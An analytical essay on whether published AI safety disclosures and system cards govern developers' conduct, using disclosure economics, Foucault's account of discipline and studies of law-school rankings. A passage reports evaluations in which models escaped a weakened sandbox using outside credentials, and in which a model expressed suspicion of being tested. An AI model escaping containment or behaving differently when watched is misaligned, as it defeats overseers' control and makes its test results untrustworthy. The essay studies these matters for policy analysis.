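# Do published safety disclosures and model cards govern AI developers' conduct?

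## What do AI developers publish about safety, and what would count as being governed by it?

A safety disclosure is any document in which an AI developer tells the public about a model's risks, tests or safeguards, or about its own safety rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft all publish them, and a few governments have begun to require them. The longest run to more than two hundred pages. A disclosure can inform the public without governing the company that wrote it. Even a long and candid report may not change any of the company's decisions about a model. But a company may also delay a release because it expects to publish a report, even a short one.

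### The documents and where they came from

A model card is a short structured document that gives one model's intended uses, test results and limits. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven co-authors proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, published in January 2019 in the proceedings of a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), part of a report by the US government's telecommunications and information agency, lists the recommended contents: basic information, intended uses, predictable unintended uses, performance broken down by factors such as the affected group, training and evaluation data, and ethical caveats. The list reflects the conference's focus and does not include weapons or systems escaping human control.

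Developers write their own model cards and publish them with their models, and the format does not require them to fill in every field. Google, OpenAI and Meta all cited the Mitchell paper as the template for their cards, yet NTIA found that they disclosed very different amounts. Meta's card for its LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, with 67% from a collection of web text called CCNet. For LLaMA 2, Meta mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. Readers cannot tell from such a gap whether the company is withholding the information or does not know it.

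Meta introduced the system card in February 2022, arguing that a product usually combines several models and that a card on one of them doesn't show how the whole product behaves. The term now covers two kinds of document. *Blueprints of Trust*, by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software vendor Red Hat (2025), reports that Meta has a library of 22 system cards that explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. OpenAI and Anthropic use the term for a longer report that accompanies a release and covers tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the reasons for releasing the model. From here on, "system card" means this kind of report. Google puts similar material in model cards and other safety documents, and Microsoft puts it in Transparency Notes. Usage can be inconsistent even within one company. In February 2026, Anthropic had to change "model card"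 to "system card" on a page of its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026).

A safety framework is a standing policy in which a developer names risk thresholds and says what it will do when a model crosses one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, commits the company to evaluate its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish the findings, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. (These are the same model, but Fable is for general use and Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users.) So at Anthropic, at least, the duty to write a system card comes from the framework. But a company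 can change its own framework. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which sets out the reasoning behind the risk judgements in its system cards, has sections on updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

California's SB 53 created the transparency report, which any frontier developer must publish on a new model. The statute defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It also requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework, so that document is no longer voluntary for them. Elsewhere, "frontier developer" is used more loosely for a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models.

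### Inside one system card

On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model strong in programming and long office tasks, along with its *System Card* (2026). The card opens in the same order as the Fable 5.1 card from three weeks earlier, which covered seven areas: the evaluations that the Responsible Scaling Policy calls for, cybersecurity, everyday safeguards, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (whether the model pursues aims its makers did not intend), the model's own welfare, and capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 tests in-house. Such a card contains three kinds of statement, often within a single paragraph: reports of test results, judgements about what the results mean, and statements of what the company is doing or will do.

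Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which means that it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It does not treat the model as having "CB-2" capabilities, which would mean replacing the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic bases this judgement on test results in which Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. The action Anthropic reports is releasing Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

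A reader can follow the reasoning, but the judgement also depends on where the company sets the threshold. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objected that Anthropic had narrowed its definition of the upper threshold from giving weapon-makers significant help to replacing scarce expertise. He noted that Anthropic called the change a revision in the policy but a clarification in the system card. If he is right, "below CB-2" is less reassuring in a later card than in an earlier one.

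On AI research and development, Anthropic reports that its internal measures do not show a sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. It judges the model to be far from able to substitute for its scientists and engineers, and says external testing produced consistent findings. That testing was done by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. METR (2026) reports that it worked unpaid, had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the draft summary before METR signed off on the final text. METR also states that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The external findings are therefore consistent with Anthropic's judgement but do not confirm it.

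Informed readers can disagree about such judgements. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted the company's conclusions on biological weapons and, tentatively, on misalignment, but rejected its conclusion on AI research. He cited a days-old METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. The estimate was for a different internal model, but he thought the two were similar enough in ability for the comparison to hold.

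The section on alignment shows that models with very different test results can receive the same risk grade. Anthropic puts the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned Opus 5.5 at "low". It had given Mythos 5.1 the same grade, raised from "very low" because of recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, and it also graded Mythos 5.2 "low". Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21% of the scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

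There may be good reason not to set the grade by the score. Mythos 5.2's outputs expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than earlier models' outputs did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes behaviour outside the tests harder to predict. Still, no reader could have worked out the grade from the percentages.

The rest of the Opus 5.5 summary is mostly test results, some of them unflattering. In agent settings, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. On cybersecurity, Anthropic writes that it has seen "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities, and that it has not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way of tricking a model past its safeguards). How much weight these statements deserve depends on how hard the company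 looked. The closest thing to a promise in this part of the summary is Anthropic's statement that it has temporarily chosen a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms, but it gives no date.

A single word can change what a developer has promised. The Opus 4.6 card restated a commitment from the previous model's card as applying to "all future models" above a certain capability. Anthropic later corrected this to "all future frontier models", the narrower wording of the original commitment.

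Anthropic's cards are also unusually detailed. After reviewing two of them, thezvi called OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 "stingy" in *GPT 5.5* and doubted that its tests would catch a new alignment problem or a new dangerous capability. Another company's card may lack information that a reader can find in the Opus 5.5 card.

### Reporting behaviour and conduct

Everything described so far is reporting, meaning what a developer writes and publishes. Conduct is how the developer trains, tests, secures and releases models. Disclosure governs a developer only if the developer acts differently because it must publish or because it has published. Having to publish matters as much as having published, since a company that expects to publish an embarrassing result may deal with the cause beforehand.

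Suppose a company finds that its new model gives usable help with malicious software in 12 of 100 trials. The staff writing the model card move the figure from the summary to an appendix, add a paragraph on the test's limits and adopt the headings that a regulator prefers. The company then releases the model on the planned day with the planned filters. Only its reporting has changed, and the same would be true if the staff had moved the figure to the front page. Disclosure would have changed the company's conduct if its head, knowing that the model card had to include the figure, had held the release for three weeks while engineers retrained the filter and brought the rate down to 2 in 100.

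Testing counts as conduct, even when a company runs a test only because the model card has a section for it. But it is a minimal form of conduct if no decision ever depends on the result.

Anthropic's corrections to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 include both kinds of change. The company published the card on June 9, 2026, and the corrections two days later. Most concerned only the text: American spellings, wrong model names on some figures, and a missing credit to an outside group. But Anthropic also rewrote its description of the safeguards on "frontier LLM development", the building of advanced language models, because the safeguards themselves had changed and now passed the work to an Opus model. Anthropic may have changed them because readers objected, or its engineers may have planned the change all along. The dates are consistent with both explanations.

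### Why the effect is hard to isolate

The effect of disclosure on a company is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done if it had published nothing and expected to publish nothing. Nobody observes what it would have done. Comparing companies that publish a lot with companies that publish little is misleading, because a careful company is likely both to publish more and to act more safely. Suppose careful developers publish full system cards and fix eight of every ten flaws their testers find, while careless developers publish nothing and fix three of every ten. If the careful developers would have fixed eight anyway, publishing caused none of the difference.

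A change in a company's conduct can also cause a change in what it discloses. A company that builds a better test for its own purposes can then report it in its model card, and an outsider who sees the two appear together may wrongly conclude that the company built the test because of the card.

Following one company over time removes the differences between companies, but other events in the meantime could also explain changes in its conduct. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the company has broadened its alignment testing to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. This is a change in conduct that the company disclosed, but the incidents themselves are an obvious cause. So is the law, since Anthropic maintains a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The release was also the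 company's first since it had publicly called for the industry to pace frontier development, which made a careless launch more awkward than usual. Business customers also give the company a reason to test, as Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe buyers who need to know a system's weaknesses before they can build it into their own operations. Expecting to have to describe the tests in a system card may or may not have contributed.

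Two kinds of evidence can separate these causes better than a comparison of dates. An internal record of managers delaying a release because of what the card would have to contain would be close to direct proof. If a company strengthened a safeguard only on the models it must report on, and not on similar models it need not report on, that would point the same way, provided that customers and regulators treated the two groups alike. Comparing dates is the weakest method because several pressures can arrive in the same week. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and its *Announcements* page records that the next day it began the roadshow for its initial public offering, a series of presentations to prospective shareholders.

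## By what steps could publication change a developer's conduct?

Publishing a system card could change a developer's conduct only through people, either readers outside the company who respond to the card or staff and managers who behave differently because they have to write it. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) describe the route through outside readers step by step. They studied eighteen disclosure policies, including restaurant hygiene grades and company accounts. None of the eighteen concerns AI, so applying their scheme to AI developers is an inference.

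### The cycle

Fung and colleagues describe disclosure as a cycle. A company publishes information, and readers consider it in decisions they were already going to make. Some decide differently as a result. The company notices, works out why, and changes its products or practices.

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models to summarise patients' letters. One developer's system card reports that its model followed malicious instructions hidden in documents in 8% of trials. The other's reports 2%, so the hospital buys that model. The first developer asks why it lost the contract, the hospital explains, and engineers train the next version to resist the attack. But if the hospital gives no reason, the developer may assume its price was too high and offer a discount, leaving the model no safer even though the card helped the hospital choose.

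According to Fung and colleagues, readers are most likely to use information in a decision when it is valuable to them, fits the way they decide, and is easy to understand. The same conditions apply to whether a company's managers use the readers' response in their own decisions. Los Angeles County's restaurant grades meet these conditions well for both diners and owners. Since 1998, restaurants there have had to post a letter from A to C in the window, so diners see the grade as they are choosing where to eat, and owners can see how many tables are empty. A two-hundred-page system card is much harder to fit into anyone's routine.

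Disclosure also gives a company more discretion than other kinds of regulation. Under a safety standard, managers know what they must do, and under a pollution tax they know what each tonne will cost. Under a disclosure rule, they have to guess what readers want from how readers behave, and neither the company nor its readers have to act on what is disclosed.

Even a completed cycle can fail to achieve its purpose. Fung and colleagues imagine shoppers who read nutrition labels and switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, which changes their behaviour without making them healthier. Similarly, customers might avoid a developer for reporting a high jailbreak rate, and the developer might respond by dropping the test.

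### Where the cycle may break for each audience

Customers have the most direct influence on a developer because they pay it. They have good reason to care about faults that would disrupt their own work, such as the hidden instructions in the hospital example. For catastrophic risks, though, the cycle is likely to fail at the start. A bank that uses a model to write software gains almost nothing by choosing the one that would least help a stranger make a pathogen, so that part of the card has little effect on its decision. A customer who does care also needs another developer to buy from. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that developers commonly train their models on as much of the internet as possible, which leaves few alternatives for a buyer who objects to the practice. Buyers would face the same problem with any risky practice that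 all the leading developers shared.

The last step of the cycle, in which a company responds to its readers, is strong when those readers are investors. Fung and colleagues examined eight policies and found only two, company accounts and restaurant grades, where managers had fully built readers' responses into their decisions. Managers of a listed company watch its share price because it affects the company's cost of capital and often executives' pay. Anthropic's move towards a public listing in November 2026 would give it a share price too. The weak step is the investors' own calculation, because a system card grades the risk of catastrophe as "low" or "very low" without estimating what an accident would cost the company. Investors may even welcome the disclosure of a dangerous capability, since a model that can find serious software flaws could be a valuable product.

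Journalists and watchdogs buy little from a developer, but they can make a long document usable by others. Shen and colleagues want disclosure rules to be written with such intermediaries in mind, because a complete account would overwhelm ordinary consumers. Publicity can also influence companies. Fung and colleagues report that some firms promised to cut toxic pollution after bad press and embarrassing demonstrations. The company's response is the step most likely to fail. If a critic complains that a system card lacks detail, the company can lengthen the card more easily than it can change its conduct. The company may also misunderstand the complaint. For example, a chemical firm might cut its total emissions when its neighbours are worried only about carcinogens.

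Staff, unlike most readers, may know whether a published statement is true. An engineer who watched colleagues cut a test short can compare the model card with what happened, then object or leave. But she often lacks the power to change the outcome. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, found that practitioners who recognise a risk may have little influence over their organisation's goals, products and deadlines. Senior researchers with rare skills probably have more influence, since their departure would hurt the developer.

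Where the law gives them the power, regulators can investigate or fine a developer without having to persuade anyone to switch products. They are most likely to fail at understanding and checking what developers disclose. Shen and colleagues think verifying disclosures about training data is probably beyond the existing privacy and consumer-protection agencies, which have few if any AI experts. If an agency can't judge how strong a test is, it has little basis for acting on the result.

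A system card published on the day of release reaches every outside audience too late to influence the decision to release the model. Fung and colleagues give a similar example, a US law that makes large employers announce a plant closure sixty days ahead, long after managers have decided on it. Outsiders who object to a model can still press the company to restrict it, but otherwise they can influence only the next one, which may come soon. Carmakers couldn't respond quickly when buyers turned away from vehicles prone to rolling over, because their design cycles took three or four years, but Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about ten weeks after Fable 5.1.

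### Changes before anyone reads

Writing a disclosure can change a company even if nobody outside ever opens it. A section heading such as "cyber capabilities" obliges somebody to find out what the model can do, and a blank under that heading may start an argument about whether the model is ready. Winecoff and Bogen examined this possibility for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-society organisation that works on technology policy. They reviewed 37 proposed formats for documenting AI systems and 22 studies of how people use such documents, and identified four pathways to better governance:

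- Documentation can inform the people who build on a model about its proper uses and its limits.
- It can help teams with different expertise discuss risks and work together on them.
- It can prompt staff to consider the ethical effects of their work and act on them.
- It can improve development and governance in general, for example by making engineers justify their choices or by leaving a record that an auditor can check.

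Most of this could happen in a company that published nothing, so publication makes a difference only through documentation that the company would otherwise have skipped. That could still be a lot of documentation, because Winecoff and Bogen found that organisations seldom prioritise it unless a regulation requires it or a client asks for it, and that staff see it as counting less than product work towards promotion.

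The evidence that documentation leads to better decisions is thin, as Winecoff and Bogen acknowledge. In one study they review, practitioners with documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting. Those without it often recognised similar concerns once the researcher asked. Both groups struggled to turn their concerns into a plan. The study supports the idea that a document can bring a problem to mind, but gives less reason to expect anyone will then fix it.

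Each of the four pathways has its own obstacle. Hurried staff copy text from another system's documentation, which can mislead the people building on the model. A deployer that gets its model from another company often cannot ask the original team what an unclear passage means. Staff may avoid recording ethical problems because they feel unqualified to judge them, or perhaps because they fear the record will reach a court or a newspaper. When engineers write documentation in a separate tool from the one they work in, they make more errors and note fewer ethical concerns.

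A model card is more likely to change a developer's conduct if the team fills it in while training the model, when it can still run any test it finds missing. A team that starts after management has fixed the release date will mostly be reconstructing what it did, which Winecoff and Bogen found to be slow and prone to error. A company can also tie the card to its procedures, so that certain answers automatically schedule a review or require a safeguard, even if the engineer who wrote them has no authority over the release.

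Having to sign a disclosure can itself change what executives focus on. Fung and colleagues recount that when a US law made chief executives sign their companies' toxic pollution reports, some said they had to focus on their total pollution for the first time, though the information had already been available inside their companies.

Anticipation is the other route that needs no reader. Fung and colleagues note that managers sometimes improve a product or cut pollution before a disclosure comes out because they expect customers, investors or employees to react to it. The company head in the earlier example, who held a release while engineers retrained a filter, acted on the same kind of expectation. This effect is easy to miss because the card will show only the better result and there will be no public reaction to study. It also depends on managers believing that readers will react, so if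 several embarrassing cards draw no reaction, managers will probably stop worrying about the next one.

Expecting publication can also make conduct worse. A manager who knows that the company must publish every result may decide not to run a test that could go badly. A duty to publish test results encourages testing only if it also leaves companies worse off when they don't test.

### What silence costs

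Most AI safety disclosure remains voluntary, so a developer with something embarrassing to report could say nothing. The unravelling argument in economics, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981, implies that silence won't protect it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) starts with the firm that has the best news. That firm discloses, so the audience knows that a silent firm is not the best. The firm with the second-best news then has a reason to disclose, and so on.

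Suppose ten developers have safety quality from 1 to 10, one at each level. Publishing is free, and disclosures are truthful. Readers cannot observe quality directly, so they credit a developer that publishes with its true quality and each silent developer with the average quality of the silent group.

If all ten developers stay silent, readers assume each has the average rating of 5.5. Those rated 6 to 10 can do better by publishing, so they publish. The average of the silent group then falls to 3, so 4 and 5 publish. The remaining three average 2, so 3 publishes, and the last two average 1.5, so 2 publishes. Nine developers have now published without any law requiring it. Only the developer rated 1 has nothing to gain by publishing, and readers can infer its rating from its silence.

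Now suppose publishing has a drawback equal to 2 points of readers' credit, which might represent staff time or what rivals learn from the document. A developer then publishes only if its quality minus 2 is higher than the credit for silence. That credit starts at 5.5, so only 8, 9 and 10 publish. The average of the remaining seven is 4, so 7 publishes for a net 5. The average then falls to 3.5, and 6 publishes for a net 4. The silent group is now 1 to 5, with an average of 3. The developer rated 5 would get 3 either way, so it stays silent, and the unravelling stops with half the developers still unpublished.

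The cost of publishing affects conduct as well as reporting. When publishing is free, a developer that raises its quality from 3 to 4 can prove it, and readers credit it with one more point. If publishing costs 2, the same developer stays silent before and after the improvement, and readers keep crediting it with 3 because they see no difference. It would have to reach 6 to gain anything, and its net gain would then be only one point for three points of improvement. If readers' credit were the only reward for safety, this cost would remove the incentive for small improvements among the least safe developers, where the public would most want it.

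The argument also depends heavily on developers telling the truth. If any developer can claim a 10 and no one can check, all ten will claim it. Sensible readers will then ignore the claims and credit everyone with 5.5, so the safest developer will have no way to stand out. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) therefore counts a seller's statement as quality disclosure only if someone can verify it independently. Much of a system card does not meet this standard. Outsiders can rerun some refusal tests on a released model, but they cannot verify the company's judgement that the risk from misalignment is "low".

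Vagueness is less of a problem than lying, at least in theory. A developer rated 4 might truthfully publish "at least 4" and hope that readers imagine a 7. Sceptical readers will assume the rating is 4, since a developer rated 7 would have published "at least 7". By the same reasoning, they would treat "we found no evidence of a critical flaw" as the most the company could honestly claim.

A developer may also be silent because it ran no test and has nothing to report. Suppose there are twenty developers, two at each level, and only one of each pair has tested its model. Publishing is free again, but a developer that has not tested cannot publish. The ten untested developers are silent whatever their quality, which raises the silent group's average. The tested developers rated 5 and above publish. Those rated 1 to 4 stay silent because the silent group's average is now 65/14, or about 4.6,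 which is higher than their own ratings. The gaps that NTIA found in model cards pose the same problem, because readers could not tell ignorance from concealment. Being able to hide among the untested also gives a developer that expects a bad result another reason not to test.

Finally, readers have to notice silence and hold it against the company. If they credited every silent developer with 5.5 whatever the others did, developers 1 to 5 would never publish. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game in which one player could choose whether to reveal private information to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and their beliefs about how the others would react were accurate on average. Many of the others were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. The market for AI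 models is very different from a laboratory game, but its feedback seems worse, if anything, because customers rarely learn that a result missing from a model card would have been alarming.

Favourable public information about a company can make the problem worse. *When Public Signals Backfire*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, examines readers who only partly account for what a company leaves out and who also see a public signal about its quality. In its experiment, participants playing companies disclosed less as the signal became more favourable, because readers used the signal to guess what was missing. Readers could end up knowing less than they would have without the signal. A developer with a strong reputation for safety might similarly benefit from leaving information out of its model card, since readers would tend to assume the best about what was missing.

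The ten-developer example also assumes that all readers agree on what a higher number means. A model that refuses more requests may please a regulator but annoy a programmer, and a company that is unsure which of them it is addressing may prefer to publish nothing. So it isn't surprising that unravelling often doesn't happen in practice, as Dranove and Jin report from their survey of healthcare, education and finance. The argument still helps identify what has to be true before silence harms a developer.

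### Three fallacies in AI transparency policy

Making disclosure compulsory may not solve the problem of silence. Shen and colleagues examined laws meant to compel disclosure of the data used to train AI models, mainly California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act. They found three fallacies, each a gap between what lawmakers expect disclosure to achieve and what it does achieve. The same gaps apply to safety disclosure, with some differences.

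The specification gap is the difference between what a disclosure is meant to achieve and what the rule requires a company to disclose. For example, a person may want to know whether a developer trained a model on her personal information. The rules require general descriptions of the data, but no current policy requires a way for her to ask about her own records. Safety disclosures can have a similar gap. Anthropic's refusal results for Opus 5.5 in agent settings exclude the extra safeguards in its products, but a hospital buying the product would want the results with those safeguards on. This gap breaks the first link in the cycle, because the information is accurate but doesn't help the reader decide.

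The enforcement gap is the difference between what a company must disclose and what anyone does to ensure that the disclosure appears and is accurate. Shen and colleagues see a warning in nutrition labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model. When the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random in 1994, it found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, and it later stopped such sampling. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. The likely penalty, under California's general unfair competition law, is at most $2,500 per violation, while an honest account of the training data could expose a developer to a far more expensive copyright suit. In terms of the unravelling argument, the law has made disclosure more expensive but has done little to penalise silence.

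Outsiders can check some safety disclosures more easily than others. They can test how a released model behaves and compare the results with its model card, but they can hardly ever reconstruct its training set by querying it. They also cannot test claims about security inside the company or about a version that only staff can use. If readers alone enforced disclosures, developers would therefore face more pressure over their released products than over their internal conduct.

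The impact gap arises when an accurate, properly enforced disclosure doesn't change what developers do. For a disclosure to change conduct, readers must understand it, have alternatives to choose from, and exert pressure that rewards better practice. Companies may find an easier response than improving. After US law made sesame an allergen that food labels must declare, more products listed it, and Shen and colleagues explain that makers were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting sesame than for omitting it. An AI developer could similarly list every risk it can think of, which would protect it against the charge of hiding something but wouldn't help readers find the risk that matters.

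The routes inside the company avoid some of these problems. A test that engineers run for the card can expose a flaw even if no customer would have understood the result and no regulator would have checked it. But these routes can still fail if the rule is badly specified. If lawyers can complete the required document from a template, without asking the engineers for new measurements, writing it will not prompt any testing or give managers a result to fear.

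## How can being made visible discipline an organisation?

Visibility may affect people in a less calculated way than when a manager delays a model because customers might dislike a test result. People who know that others can see them may come to judge themselves by the observer's standard, and keep doing so when nobody is looking. If people inside AI companies did this, a system card could change the companies' conduct even if no customer acted on it. Researchers have looked for this process in universities, companies and governments. Some found it, while others found organisations that changed what they showed the observer but otherwise carried on as before.

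### Discipline, step by step

The French philosopher Michel Foucault used "discipline" to mean control that works by observing people and comparing them with a norm until they correct themselves. In *The means of correct training*, Foucault (1977) identifies the instruments of discipline as hierarchical observation, normalising judgement and the examination. He drew his examples mostly from the armies, schools and workshops of seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Europe.

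Observation starts with arranging places and staff so that supervisors can see people at work. The planner of the École Militaire, a French officers' school, wanted a window in the corridor wall of each pupil's room and a raised platform in the dining room for the inspectors' tables. In the older manufactories, inspectors came from outside to apply the regulations. The large factories instead employed clerks and foremen who watched the workers themselves all day, including their skill, promptness and zeal, and who were supervised in turn.

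Observation does little unless the observer has a norm to compare people with. A court punishes forbidden acts, but a disciplinary institution also punishes people for falling short of the norm. Foucault cites the rules of an 1809 workshop, under which anyone absent for more than five minutes without warning lost credit for half a day. A pupil who had forgotten the previous day's catechism had to learn it again without a mistake. Penalties could be so slight that, in one manual for teachers, a certain coldness or a question counted as punishment if it made the child feel the offence. The norm came partly from written rules and partly from observed regularities, such as the time pupils usually took to learn an exercise, so a person could fall below it without breaking a rule.

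The examination combines observation and judgement. At set times, an examiner observes each person, compares their performance with the norm and writes down the result. Anyone who holds the record can then compare people with one another and with their own past results.

Self-correction is the last step, and Foucault's best-known illustration of it is the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century. The cells form a ring around a central tower. The guard can see into every cell, but the prisoners cannot see whether the guard is there. They have to assume that he is, so they begin to police themselves. The panopticon needs far fewer watchers than the plague town that Foucault describes in the same chapter of *Discipline and Punish* (1977). In that town, the authorities put guards at every gate and sentinels at the end of every street,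 and an official toured each quarter daily.

Foucault's account of discipline concerns individual people. As Raffnsøe, Mennicken and Miller (2017) point out in *The Foucault Effect in Organization Studies*, he had little interest in formal organisations. The researchers who first applied his account to organisations mostly studied how managers watch workers, for example through the information systems that support just-in-time manufacturing. It is harder to explain how being observed disciplines an organisation itself, because a company can't feel embarrassed. An outside judgement can discipline a company only by affecting particular people inside it, such as a director whose job depends on the result or an engineer who is ashamed of it.

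### Governing at a distance

In the late 1970s, Foucault widened his account to include governmentality, his term for governing at a distance by shaping how others govern themselves. He also called this "the conduct of conduct". *Governmentality* traces the idea to the sixteenth century, when writers on religion, education and the state were asking how to govern oneself, how to govern others and whose government people would accept.

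A regulator disciplines chemical plants when it ranks them every week by how much they leak, until each manager checks the figures before anything else. Another regulator tells each plant to appoint a risk officer, list its own hazards, set its own targets and publish its progress. The manager can choose the targets, but she now thinks of the plant as a list of hazards and of herself as the person who must answer for them. An authority that governs in this second way leaves many decisions to the people it governs, but it sets the questions they must answer and the terms in which they answer them.

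Discipline brings conduct closer to a norm, whereas governmentality works through choices that people make for themselves. Raffnsøe and colleagues describe research on discipline as focused on surveillance and subjugation, and research on governmentality as focused on techniques that operate on people "as free persons". They also warn against treating control and freedom as opposites. An authority can use both methods at once, but their effects should differ. Organisations under discipline should become more alike in whatever the examiner measures. Under governmentality, they may still do quite different things while describing and planning them in the same terms.

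### Law schools and their rankings

The fullest study of how publicity disciplines an organisation is *The Discipline of Rankings*, which the sociologists Michael Sauder and Wendy Espeland published in 2009. It examines why a magazine's ranking changed American law schools so much when most of the people running them thought it a poor measure of legal education.

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* first ranked law schools in 1987 and has done so every year since 1990. It had no authority over them. At the time of the study, its formula gave 40% of the weight to reputation, measured by surveys of academics, lawyers and judges. Another 25% went to selectivity in admissions, including entrants' scores on the LSAT, the standard admissions test. Graduates' success in finding work counted for 20%, and the school's resources for 15%.

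Sauder and Espeland conducted well over a hundred interviews with deans, other administrators and professors, and visited schools at different levels of the ranking. Their interviewees described changes throughout the schools' work:

- Schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high test scores, which left less for applicants who needed financial help. They also spent more on brochures for academics at other schools, who might be voting in the reputation survey.
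- Admissions staff gave test scores more weight. They sometimes turned down applicants they would otherwise have wanted, because a low score would hurt the school's average.
- Careers staff spent more of their time tracking down graduates to record whether they had jobs, and less of it advising students. Deans and admissions directors worried about losing their own jobs if the school's position fell, and some interviewees knew of people who had.

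These are changes in conduct, though many of them didn't improve teaching. Interviews can't show exactly how much of each change the ranking caused, since schools were competing for good students before it existed. But many of the interviewees could remember how their schools had worked earlier, and they had no obvious reason to attribute the changes to a ranking they disliked. Their accounts also fit a separate statistical study from 2006, in which Sauder and Ryon Lancaster found that changes in a school's rank affected the number and strength of its applicants.

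Schools tried to limit the ranking's influence, and most deans signed a yearly letter that told applicants to give it little weight. This did not work, partly because deans did not control who read the ranking. Applicants used it to choose a school, employers used it to decide where to recruit, and alumni and university presidents asked about any drop. Students were angry when their school fell. Many schools had very similar overall scores, so a small change in the data could move a school several places, and a school that had not changed could fall because others had improved. Deans therefore could not safely decide that their school was good enough and stop paying attention to the ranking.

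The ranking also affected how administrators thought. Sauder and Espeland describe three ways people absorbed a standard that many of them rejected. The first was anxiety about the next year's result. The second was the ranking's allure, since even its critics enjoyed rising and announced it when they did. The third was resistance, because administrators who wanted to outwit the formula had to study it closely and came to see the school through the figures that mattered most in it.

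One form of this resistance was gaming, which means improving a measured result without improving what it is meant to measure. Suppose a school has nine full-time students with scores of 150, 152, 154, 156, 158, 160, 162, 164 and 166, so the median is 158. If *U.S. News* counts only full-time students, the school can raise its median to 160 by moving the two lowest scorers to its part-time programme, although it still teaches the same nine people. Some law schools did reclassify weaker entrants in this way, and in 2009 *U.S. News* began to count part-time students as well. Attempts to escape the measure therefore led to closer monitoring, and each new rule gave administrators more detail to master.

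Discipline needs a measure that people cannot ignore, but it seems not to need an authority with a plan. The designer of Foucault's panopticon wants the prisoners to reform, whereas nobody designed the magazine's ranking of American law schools to reform legal education. The magazine's business was selling copies, but its ranking disciplined the schools because it was the only one that mattered to them.

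### Business schools, states and First Nations

Several publications rank business schools, including the *Financial Times*, *BusinessWeek* and *The Economist*. In an earlier article, Sauder and Espeland argued that this helps a school, because a dean who does badly in one ranking can point to another. Rasche, Hommel and Cornuel (2012), in *Discipline as Institutional Maintenance*, nevertheless think rankings discipline business schools too. In their account, rankings make individuals' performance visible, define what is normal and shape how people understand themselves. All three effects reinforce the ranking, because staff who build their routines around it give it a permanent place in the school.

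Rasche and colleagues' evidence is mainly that business schools have repeatedly failed to get rid of rankings. The *Financial Times* withdrew its ranking in 1998 after fierce criticism, but brought it back a year later. Harvard and Wharton announced in 2004 that they would stop supplying data to the media, but rankings kept growing in importance. Rasche and colleagues acknowledge the simpler explanation that schools want the recognition and applicants want an easy guide. Their paper develops a theory but does not test it against that alternative, so it is weaker evidence of discipline than the law school interviews.

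Governments face similar ratings. Löwenheim (2008), in *Examining the State*, studies the indicators that international bodies and powerful states use to score how well other countries govern themselves. A poor country cannot simply ignore a bad score, because powerful states carry out many of these examinations or adopt the results. Löwenheim also argues that the scoring "responsibilises" states, meaning that it treats each one as capable of making the correct choices, so a failure looks like the state's own fault. This draws attention away from any part that powerful states and international bodies played in causing the problem.

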